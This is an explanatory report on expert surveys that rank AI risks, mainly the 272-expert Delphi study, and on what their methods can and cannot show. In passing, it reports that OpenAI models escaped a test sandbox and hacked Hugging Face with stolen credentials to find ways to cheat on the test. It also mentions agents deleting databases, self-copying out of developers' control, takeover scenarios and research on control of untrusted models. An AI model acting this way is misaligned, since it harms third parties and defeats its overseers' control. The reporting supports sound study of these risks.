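# Surveys of AI safety professionals on priority risks: what rankings of autonomous systems, cyber misuse and CBRN threats can and cannot show

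## What do these surveys rank, and what does "priority" mean?

Surveys of AI risk priorities ask people with relevant expertise which harms from artificial intelligence deserve the most attention. Some go to AI safety professionals, whose work is to study, test, govern or reduce harms from AI. Others go to AI researchers, national security staff or mixed panels. Readers often take the answers as a ranking of three dangers: AI systems that act outside human control, people using AI to attack computers, and AI that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

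The July 2026 International Business Times story *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* had a headline ending "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", and its list of the experts' top five concerns began with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%. That figure is an average probability, not a share of scientists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts judge how likely various levels of harm were. Those who rated dangerous capabilities gave an average probability of 21.5% to catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In a separate question, the experts picked their three greatest concerns. By coincidence, 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities, but weapons and cyberattacks came first.

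Other accounts of the same study gave different lists. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, listed the experts' top priorities as cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressure and governance failure. MIT's business school, where other team members work, called the risks "urgent" in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Someone who saw only the first headline would not know what counts as a dangerous capability, who the scientists were, what else was on the 24-entry list, or whether the experts had judged how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, or how much it worried them.

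### The three categories and their edges

Autonomous-systems risk is the risk of harm from AI systems that act without effective human direction. The most extreme form is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. A clear example would be a model that copies itself to an outside server, unasked, so that its developer cannot shut it down. *Our Research Agenda*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes 50 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself in this way.

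Experts have not settled how severe a situation must be to count as "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions and found that the International AI Safety Report, a large scientific review, uses the term only for cases with no clear path back to human control, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be permanent. Two respondents who agree on every fact about today's systems could therefore give loss of control very different likelihoods because they define it differently.

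Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. If such a weapon does what its commander wants, the danger comes from how people use it, so Saeri and colleagues grouped lethal autonomous weapons with cyberattacks and CBRN in an item on weapons. A weapon would also be an autonomous-systems problem only if it stopped obeying its commander. The vocabulary can blur this distinction. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" in defence documents can mean an adversary seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, and a military respondent who sees "autonomous systems" on a questionnaire may well think of drones.

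Cyber misuse means people using AI to attack computer systems, as when a criminal gang has a model write ransomware to lock a hospital's files. A much harder case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its most capable models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. O'Brien (2026), in *Unprecedented*, reported that OpenAI had relaxed the models' guardrails and told them to use "complex attack paths", because the test was supposed to run in isolation. The models found a way onto the internet. Although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into its servers, where they looked for information that would let them cheat on the test.

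*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) treats the attack on Hugging Face as an autonomous-systems incident, as its title shows. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by O'Brien, rejected that reading because people chose to switch off the safeguards and the system followed their instructions. Cools has a point about blame, but that doesn't settle which category the incident belongs in. The AI Security Institute defines cyber misuse by AI systems "being used" for malicious activity, and autonomous-systems risk partly by harmful action without meaningful human oversight. No person wanted Hugging Face attacked, so the incident fits the second definition better, even though the means was a cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues drew a similar line, since their weapons and cyberattacks item covers harm that requires a human to wield the AI. But a survey respondent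 who saw only the word "cyber", with no definition, could reasonably count the incident there.

In these surveys, CBRN risk is the risk that AI helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials. A clear example is a model helping a terrorist group produce a nerve agent. A less clear one is a biologist working on vaccines who asks a model to predict how a virus might change to escape existing immunity. The work is legitimate and useful, but the same predictions could help someone design a weapon. The AI Security Institute would classify this as "dual-use science", its term for the risks from AI that is highly capable at scientific tasks, where the same skill brings both benefits and dangers.

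"Dual-use science" and "CBRN" therefore overlap only partly, because the first label starts from a capability and the second from a weapon. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a model's biological skill as a hazard that may or may not lead to harm, and characterises CBRN risk as deliberate misuse by humans. On that view, the vaccine research is dual-use science and becomes a CBRN risk when someone intends to use it for a weapon. A respondent who thinks the skill itself is the problem will express more alarm about "dual-use science" than about "CBRN", and one who thinks few people want such weapons may do the same for a different reason.

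### Where the grouping comes from

Official lists included the three categories before most of these surveys went out. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, had headings for "Dual Use Science risks" and "Cyber" under misuse, alongside disinformation, and gave loss of control its own heading. It did not rank these risks. It noted that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to biological risk, and that many thought loss of control very unlikely.

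The AI Security Institute's research agenda now lists six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute picks them by asking which risks could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, which risks the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and which solutions a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver. The last criterion is a sensible way to divide up work, but it doesn't measure how large a risk is. The institute expects the list to change.

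AI companies arrived at a similar set through their safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for and contain severe risks. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, found that the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous capabilities. They added that such categories can overlap, since an attacker could use a highly autonomous model to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI has changed its list over time. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The 2025 version, the *Preparedness Framework*, covered biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers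 cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four that Chin reports from the EU code. OpenAI thus dropped persuasion in 2025 and more or less restored it in 2026 as harmful manipulation, but it would be odd to infer that the danger itself had disappeared and returned.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company includes a capability in its framework when the risk it brings is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria exclude harms that nobody knows how to measure, as well as slow harms that people can partly repair, however much total damage they do. Raman and colleagues think the criteria are too narrow and push aside problems such as large-scale discrimination and the erosion of democratic norms. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues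 (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and found that most came close to zero on commitments to look for risks not already known.

Researchers then borrow the list. Chin chose to study CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because the leading laboratories typically assess them. A shared vocabulary is useful, but when a survey offers these categories and respondents rank them highly, some of their agreement predates the survey. Respondents may have spent years working under those headings. A longer list constrains respondents less, but it still draws on existing categories. The 24 categories in the study by Saeri and colleagues, for example, came from a review of 74 earlier frameworks.

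### Five meanings of "priority"

A person who calls a risk a priority may mean that it is likely, or that it would be terrible if it happened, however unlikely. Risk managers usually combine the two into expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to rank risks this way. Personal concern is different, because what a person worries about can depend on dread, recent news or their own field. A funder deciding where to put the next million pounds needs to know the value of extra work, meaning how much harm it would prevent. That depends on how many people are already working on the problem and whether anything they do helps.

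These meanings can disagree completely. The figures below are invented, and A, B and C do not stand for the three categories above.

| Invented risk | Likelihood over five years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Respondents naming it their greatest worry | Expected deaths a fixed extra budget would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% (1st) | 100 (3rd) | 40 (3rd) | 35% (2nd) | 20 (1st) |
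| B | 10% (2nd) | 2,000 (2nd) | 200 (1st) | 20% (3rd) | 4 (3rd) |
| C | 1% (3rd) | 10,000 (1st) | 100 (2nd) | 45% (1st) | 10 (2nd) |

No two columns rank the risks in the same order, and each risk comes first in at least one, so experts who agreed on every number in the table could still name three different "top" risks. Risk B has the largest expected toll, at 10% of 2,000 deaths, but it is the worst place to spend new money because the extra budget in this example would cut its toll by only 2%, while it would halve A's. Risk C worries the most people and would kill the most if it happened, but it probably will not happen.

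MIT Sloan chose the word "urgency", which also involves timing. A moderate risk may need attention this year because it will soon be too late to prevent, while a larger one can wait. A survey that asks only about harm over the next five years does not measure how soon action is needed.

### How surveys ask, and whom

Most surveys in this field use one or more of four question formats, and each suits some of these meanings better than others.

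In a rating question, respondents score every risk on a scale, say from 1 to 5. This produces a lot of information, but respondents can rate every risk as serious, so scores tend to bunch together. Whether the scale measures severity, likelihood or concern depends on its labels, and if those are vague, each respondent will decide what they mean.

In a top-three question, each respondent picks three items from a list, sometimes in order, and the surveyor reports the share who picked each one. The result reads as a ranking, which is probably why it is repeated so often. The shares don't show how big any of the risks is, and a risk that every respondent considers the fourth most important scores zero.

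Rating and top-three questions are both closed, meaning that respondents work from a list the surveyor wrote. An open question lets people answer in their own words, so it can turn up risks that no institution has thought to monitor. An analyst then has to sort the answers into groups, and decides, instead of the respondent, whether "an agent that hacks its way out of a laboratory" goes under cyber or autonomy.

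Surveys that use probability estimates ask, for example, how likely AI is to cause more than a million deaths by 2030. Because the question defines an event and a date, the answer at least has a fixed meaning, and in principle people can later check whether the event happened. But few people have practice in estimating the probability of unprecedented events. Readers also mistake the probabilities for shares of respondents, as in the "one in five" headline. None of the four formats measures the value of extra work unless the surveyor asks about it directly.

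Surveys can also mix formats. Saeri and colleagues used ratings, probabilities and a top-three question in one Delphi study, a type of survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. Their panel came from industry, academia, government and civil society. Other surveys cover a single group, such as AI safety professionals, national security practitioners or AI researchers in general. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy view does not show how they rank the risks, because one researcher may want a slowdown for fear of losing control of AI and another for fear of engineered disease.

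The names of the respondent groups are less precise than they sound. An engineer who tests models for hacking skill at an AI company could answer one survey as a safety professional, another as an AI researcher and a third as an industry representative.

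## What did the 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts find?

The "one in five" headline comes from a study by the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. Most earlier surveys had asked how dangerous AI is as a whole, but Saeri and colleagues wanted estimates that would let people compare individual AI risks. They collected the answers in late 2025 and published them in June 2026. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design, but did not influence the analysis.

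### Who answered

Panelists needed either two years in a relevant job (for example, at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency) or three substantive research contributions on AI risk or governance. Of the 272 panelists, 269 met the job requirement and 228 met both.

The team recruited experts by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, inviting colleagues whom participants nominated (snowball sampling), letting people volunteer through a public form, and approaching others through professional networks. It could track responses only for the emails and nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The panel as a whole has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the public form and ignored it. The authors warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about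 it more than other experts do.

Panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Of the 227 whose type of employer is known, 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organisations. Only twelve worked for governments and nine for companies that build the most advanced AI. The panel was mostly researchers, so its answers don't show what officials or AI companies think. Many panellists became co-authors of the paper, although a core team of five designed the study and the panellists answered anonymously.

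The first round, in September 2025, collected ratings and optional written reasons. In October the experts saw charts of the group's answers alongside the anonymous reasons, and could change their own ratings. They repeated this in November, and 214 people (79%) finished all three rounds. The survey pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

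Some panellists argued with one another. In the third round, the page on AI systems pursuing their own goals included an AI-written summary of earlier comments, including some experts' view that AI has no goals of its own. One panellist objected that this view took "agency" too literally. The panellist wrote that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own checklist is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one, whatever is going on inside it.

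Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Of the risks most relevant here, 125 experts claimed knowledge of AI misalignment (systems acting against the goals of their designers or users), 120 of dangerous capabilities, and 84 of weapons and cyberattacks. The weapons and cyberattacks estimate therefore rests on fewer than a third of the 272 experts. Letting people skip unfamiliar topics is sensible, but it means that partly different groups rated each risk, and the authors acknowledge that specialists may be especially alarmed about their own field.

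### How they rated a risk

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur between 2025 and 2030. Someone who expected a few dozen deaths but thought millions were possible might put 70 points on "substantial", 10 on "catastrophic" and the rest in between. Experts did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

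A written scale defined the levels across ten areas of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
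| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The study calculates two figures from these answers. The probability of catastrophe is the average number of points that experts put on level 5. Mean severity is the average level, weighted by the points on each. The paper's list of the "five most severe" risks is based on mean severity.

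Two risks can have the same mean severity but very different chances of catastrophe. The mean would be 4 if an expert put all 100 points on "severe", or if they put 25 on "negligible" and 75 on "catastrophic". Mean severity is also not the same as expected harm, because each financial level above the first spans at least a hundredfold range of losses, yet moving up a level adds only 1 to the score.

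### Is one catastrophe as bad as another?

The levels are hard to compare across areas of harm. The "severe" level starts at about 100 casualties or a loss of $100 million, which equates to $1 million per casualty. The "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which equates to $100,000 per death. Election interference is placed at the same level as a loss of less than $1 million, which few people who care about elections would accept. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in may belong at the level of more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also note that an expert may have concentrated on whichever area was easiest to quantify.

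A wave of ransomware could count as catastrophic through its financial cost without killing anyone. The scale also has no level above 5 for far worse disasters, so an AI system that escaped control and wiped out humanity would score the same as $100 billion in losses. Experts who worry about loss of control mainly because it could be permanent or kill everyone could express that only by putting more points on the top level.

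The team tested the scale on six people, who talked through their reasoning as they answered. The financial threshold for catastrophe was originally $10 billion, but the team raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The upper limit for "severe" stayed at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level.

Even the higher threshold may be easy to reach, depending on how a panellist read it. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already exceed the catastrophic level, which they put at $20 billion a year. That figure, which also appears in comments on discrimination and false information, looks like $100 billion divided by five years. On this reading, five years of ordinary cybercrime would add up to a catastrophe without any single disaster. But the written scale also describes the financial level as "economic collapse",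 which steady losses to cybercrime are not. It doesn't specify whether the dollar amounts refer to one event or a five-year total, so two experts with identical expectations about cybercrime could have given very different chances of catastrophe.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) used the single-event reading and reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". But some of that probability may reflect financial or political harm with few deaths. And the experts were estimating the chance that dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm, not the chance that AI would acquire them.

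### What the experts estimated

| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |

The business-as-usual figure for misalignment is approximate because it is calculated from the paper's statement that mitigations cut the probability by 8 percentage points, to 9%. Dangerous capabilities ranks first by half a point, much less than the uncertainty in either figure.

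Three risks tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics, which is the danger that companies or states racing each other will release unsafe systems. Power centralization followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. These are the top five by mean severity, although Axios reported that they "stood out with higher probabilities". False information had an estimated 12.8% chance of catastrophe, well below the roughly 17% for misalignment, which was not in the top five.

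Misalignment missed the top five even though its chance of catastrophe was about the same as that of competitive dynamics, at 16.6%. Its raters must have put more of their remaining points on the milder levels. One panellist's reasoning may explain why. The panellist argued that a single superintelligent system would be either aligned or catastrophic, with little in between, but expected many narrow agents causing smaller economic and social damage instead, and so gave a less polarised answer.

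The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Experts differed most over how many points to put on the catastrophic level. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about those with precedents, such as cybercrime. For questions on who is vulnerable and who is responsible, the study defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median. It applied no such test to severity, so 17% and 21% can't be described as figures the experts agreed on.

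Each of the three probabilities fell by a little under half when experts assumed pragmatic mitigations. This doesn't show that money spent on these risks would be well spent. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find these risks easier to reduce, that they may know of work already under way, or that the probabilities may have started higher and so had more room to drop. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations. The team also described the scenario only briefly, so each expert had to imagine their own set of measures. The team did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

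### Why the study cannot put the three risks in order

The "weapons and cyberattacks" category includes CBRN and lethal autonomous weapons, so an expert who considered a catastrophic cyberattack likely and an AI-designed virus far-fetched had to give one answer for both. If the experts were consistent, the category's 21.0% is the upper limit for each danger in it, since a part cannot be more likely than the whole. Almost any split within that limit is possible. Reanalysing the team's published data cannot separate the dangers, because no expert gave a separate answer for each.

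Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that the category ranked high because AI is well suited to coding and modern infrastructure depends on software that hackers can attack. His explanation would suggest that cyberattacks were the main concern. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the survey didn't test it.

The "dangerous capabilities" category poses a different problem because it combines misuse with autonomy. Its definition includes skill at deception, persuasion, weapons development, cyberattacks, AI development and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself). The harm can come from malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunctions. The category therefore covers both a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen and a model copying itself to escape its developers. It also overlaps with the misalignment category, whose definition includes systems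 that use dangerous capabilities to seek power.

Saeri and colleagues accept in a footnote that an AI helping to make a bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Their supplement defends the categories partly by saying they were designed to be mutually exclusive, so that experts could rate clearly distinct risks, but these three overlap.

The panellists' written reasons confirm this, as biological and cyber disasters appear under more than one category. Under dangerous capabilities, one expert cited deaths from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and another warned about the CBRN risks of specialised biology models. Under misalignment, one expected AI agents capable of sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and another imagined a system that accidentally creates a deadly virus while running laboratory experiments. Adding the three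 percentages would therefore count some scenarios two or three times.

The study can't show whether loss of control is a bigger danger than cyber misuse, or whether either is bigger than CBRN. Anyone who ranked dangerous capabilities first and labeled that category "autonomy" would be counting a good deal of deliberate misuse as autonomy. The survey used broad categories because it was already very long, with 24 risks, two scenarios and further questions about who was vulnerable and responsible. That was a fair compromise for a broad overview of AI risks, but this comparison needs a different survey.

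### A second question, a different ranking

In a separate question, experts could choose their top three from all 24 risks, whatever their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6%). Loss of consensus reality means that people stop sharing a common set of facts.

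Nearly three-quarters of the experts left even the leading risk out of their top three. The published percentages don't quite fit a panel of 272, because no whole number of people out of 272 rounds to 21.6%. All five percentages fit 213 respondents, close to the 214 who finished every round. If 213 people answered, 57 of them put weapons and cyberattacks in their top three.

Only three of the five most severe risks were also among the top five concerns. The other two, competitive dynamics and false information, were replaced by two other risks to public information and debate. The two rankings differed more on overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting AI in a medical emergency. It ranked 8th among the top concerns but 20th by severity.

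The study suggests that risks outside an expert's own field may have come to mind more easily, or that experts cared about things the severity scale didn't capture. The experts' comments give some support to the second explanation. One expert wanted risks that are hard to prevent and may be irreversible, and so left out those that seemed likely but fixable, such as privacy breaches. This expert picked overreliance, thinking that people who gradually hand their judgment to machines would find it hard to take back. Another chose privacy and security because failures there make fraud, manipulation and attacks on infrastructure easier. A third chose harms that were already happening, and a fourth combined likelihood with scale.

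These experts used different meanings of "priority", all of which the question allowed, so the top-three list is a poor check on the severity ranking. The respondents also differed, since 84 self-declared specialists rated the severity of weapons and cyberattacks, while the whole panel could name that category as a concern. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked high on both lists despite these differences, which gives the result some weight. But both lists used the same broad category, so neither shows which specific dangers people had in mind.

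The share who chose misalignment is less clear from press coverage. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* put it at 18%. But the article also ranked fraud and scams first, at 27%, while the paper ranks weapons and cyberattacks first, so the article's other figures from that chart, including the 18%, can't be relied on.

### The 10% figures and their critics

In the study's best-known finding, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The University of Queensland announced this as at least a 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes from AI", which sounds like an estimate for all AI risks combined, but the experts never made one. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the catastrophes all occurred in the same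 scenarios, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The researchers expect catastrophes to be correlated and warn against inferring a combined probability.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, on the project's own website, makes the same mistake as the "one in five" headline by describing its chart as showing the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". An average of 20% could come from every expert giving that category 20 points, or from a fifth of them giving it 100 and the rest none.

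Vasco Grilo raised a more basic objection in a comment on the forum post announcing the study, Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk, not just AI. If they would hardly change, AI may not have increased the danger, and people may just associate it with existing dangers because it is becoming part of almost everything. No reply from Slattery appears beneath the comment.

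Grilo has a point, because the survey had no scenario without AI. Its two scenarios differ only in how hard people try to make AI safe. The panellist who counted cyberattacks involving AI as already catastrophic didn't subtract the attacks that criminals would have carried out anyway. Another described environmental damage as severe even before AI added to it. The objection applies strongly to cybercrime but less to misalignment, which couldn't exist without AI, and this makes the two even harder to compare.

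A panellist quoted by PPC Land called the question on inequality and unemployment "severely flawed" for a related reason. If 200 graphic designers each lost a year's work to AI, the losses would count as "substantial" even if society as a whole benefited. The scale measures total harm and ignores benefits, as is normal in risk assessment, so a high score doesn't imply that AI will leave people worse off overall.

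Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as a summary of what the panel believes, not as calibrated frequencies, and note that experts in a subject often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Slattery told MIT Sloan that the team was only identifying what experts thought deserved attention, not predicting that these outcomes would definitely happen. The 10% line is a reference point, and small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

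The answer format may also have raised the figures. An expert who had no idea what to expect and spread the points evenly would put 20 of them on "catastrophic". The leading risks scored well above the 3.0 mean severity that an even spread would produce, so their raters leaned towards the worse outcomes. But a habit of leaving a few points on every level could help explain why experts gave even exposure to toxic content at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after mitigations. That is high for a category that covers hate speech and pornography, and one panellist thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years.

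The team's policy argument relies on the 10% threshold more heavily than these cautions justify. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. An earlier MIT Sloan summary described the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The paper's sources for the tolerability claim include guidelines for American dams, where engineers can study the structure and the record of past failures. Any sensible regulator would want to act on a real 10% chance of a million deaths, but dam-safety thresholds were not designed for the study's figures, which average beliefs about outcomes ranging from mass death to large financial losses from cybercrime.

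## What do people who work on AI safety say?

The Delphi study's categories mixed autonomous systems, cyber misuse and CBRN threats together, so its results can't be used to rank the three. A survey of specialists might produce a ranking, since people who know a subject well can answer narrower questions. Three recent studies surveyed people who work on AI safety or build advanced AI, and a fourth records what people in the field thought in 2020.

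### What Summit attendees want more of

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people who lead work on existential risks. These are threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. In February 2026, before that year's Summit, the organisers asked attendees how high the risk is, when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), and which problems deserve more effort. They published the answers of the 59 people who gave permission. The organisers describe attendees as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety, although critics say they represent only part of the field.

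The median respondent gave a 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The mean was higher, at 34%, partly because nine people put the chance at 70% or more. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The Summit figure of 25% measures something different from the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The Delphi figure covers one category of AI risk up to 2030, and financial losses alone can count. The Summit figure runs to the end of the century and covers far worse outcomes from any cause, since the question did not mention AI. One respondent, who thought full extinction would be hard to cause, put most of their probability on the knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

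Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still strongly influenced it, even if no humans like today's existed. A third used the word only for a future in which few or no human values survive. All three were describing some form of lost control, but they would probably disagree about whether a given future counted toward the 25%.

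The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The definition includes jobs such as barber and builder, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to put the risk higher, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

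The organisers then asked whether the community working on existential risks should put more or less into each of several problems, "on the current margin". Answers ran from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The highest average, +0.78, went to AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future good, not just survivable, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, the closest match to loss of control, averaged −0.14.

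On average, respondents favoured slightly less work on misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards less.

A low score also doesn't mean that attendees consider the danger small, because the question was about extra resources and misalignment has been this community's main concern for years. One respondent thought all the problems were extremely important, so answered mainly according to which seemed most neglected. The question did not specify whether more for one problem meant less for another. Anyone who assumed a fixed budget had to give something a lower score, and the problem that already gets the most attention was an obvious choice.

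One survey respondent applied the same reasoning to biological risk, wanting the community to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were the most likely to deal with it soon. The respondent also thought these agencies were a likely source of authoritarian takeover and so would not guard against it. This is a sensible view about how to divide the work. But an official in one of those agencies would be wrong to conclude from this that bioterrorism is a low priority, because the respondent's advice depends on those agencies already working on it.

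Respondents could also name up to three fields that should get significantly more resources. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14. One respondent chose information security, biosecurity and nuclear security because they saw these as the ways to prevent a takeover. On this view, cyber and CBRN defences help prevent loss of control, because an AI system trying to seize power would probably need to hack something or build a weapon. Respondents can't express this view on a list that treats loss of control, cyber misuse and CBRN threats as competing priorities.

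### Which research would pay off

The Summit survey covered whole problems, whereas O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about specific lines of technical research. They ran the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, to help funders choose what to support. Their list of 105 research areas in 20 categories ranged from the mathematics of deep learning to the security of data centres, but left out policy and governance.

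The team invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written the papers it used as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, about one in ten. Of the 43 who described themselves, roughly half were academics, most of the rest worked in industry or at non-profits, and only one worked for a government. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them, which produced 546 assessments, about five per area.

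Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

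The team then multiplied the two averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's importance score by its tractability score, for a maximum of 25, because they thought an area should do well on both to deserve priority. An area that scores 5 and 2 gets 10, while one that scores 3.5 on both gets 12.25, although both pairs add up to 7. CBRN evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability, which gives 20.22.

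They ranked the 76 areas that at least three people rated on both questions. Research on predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. The areas closest to this report's three risks ranked as follows.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN evaluations | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
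| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Cyber evaluations | 5 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 9 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 18.06 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 58 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 |

Respondents were judging research, so the order at the top of this table (CBRN, rogue AI, hacking) is not a ranking of the dangers themselves. CBRN evaluations could score well because CBRN weapons are the greatest danger or because a modest sum buys a useful test, and the score doesn't show which. On importance alone, deception evaluations scored higher than CBRN evaluations, which tied with the oversight of agents.

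The last two rows show that the ranking can differ greatly from the size of the danger. Control mechanisms are ways to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users. They and the work on self-copying both address loss of control, and respondents rated the two equally important. The work on self-copying ranks 43 places lower because respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. If they were right, it is a poor choice for a small funder, but the high cost of preventing the danger doesn't make it smaller.

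The importance question sets a low bar for harm, so a respondent could strongly agree both about research that would prevent a few hundred deaths and about research that would prevent human extinction. The scale measures how strongly respondents agree, not how much harm they think the work would prevent. Multiplying these scores treats "agree" (4) as worth exactly twice "disagree" (2), but respondents weren't asked to make that comparison.

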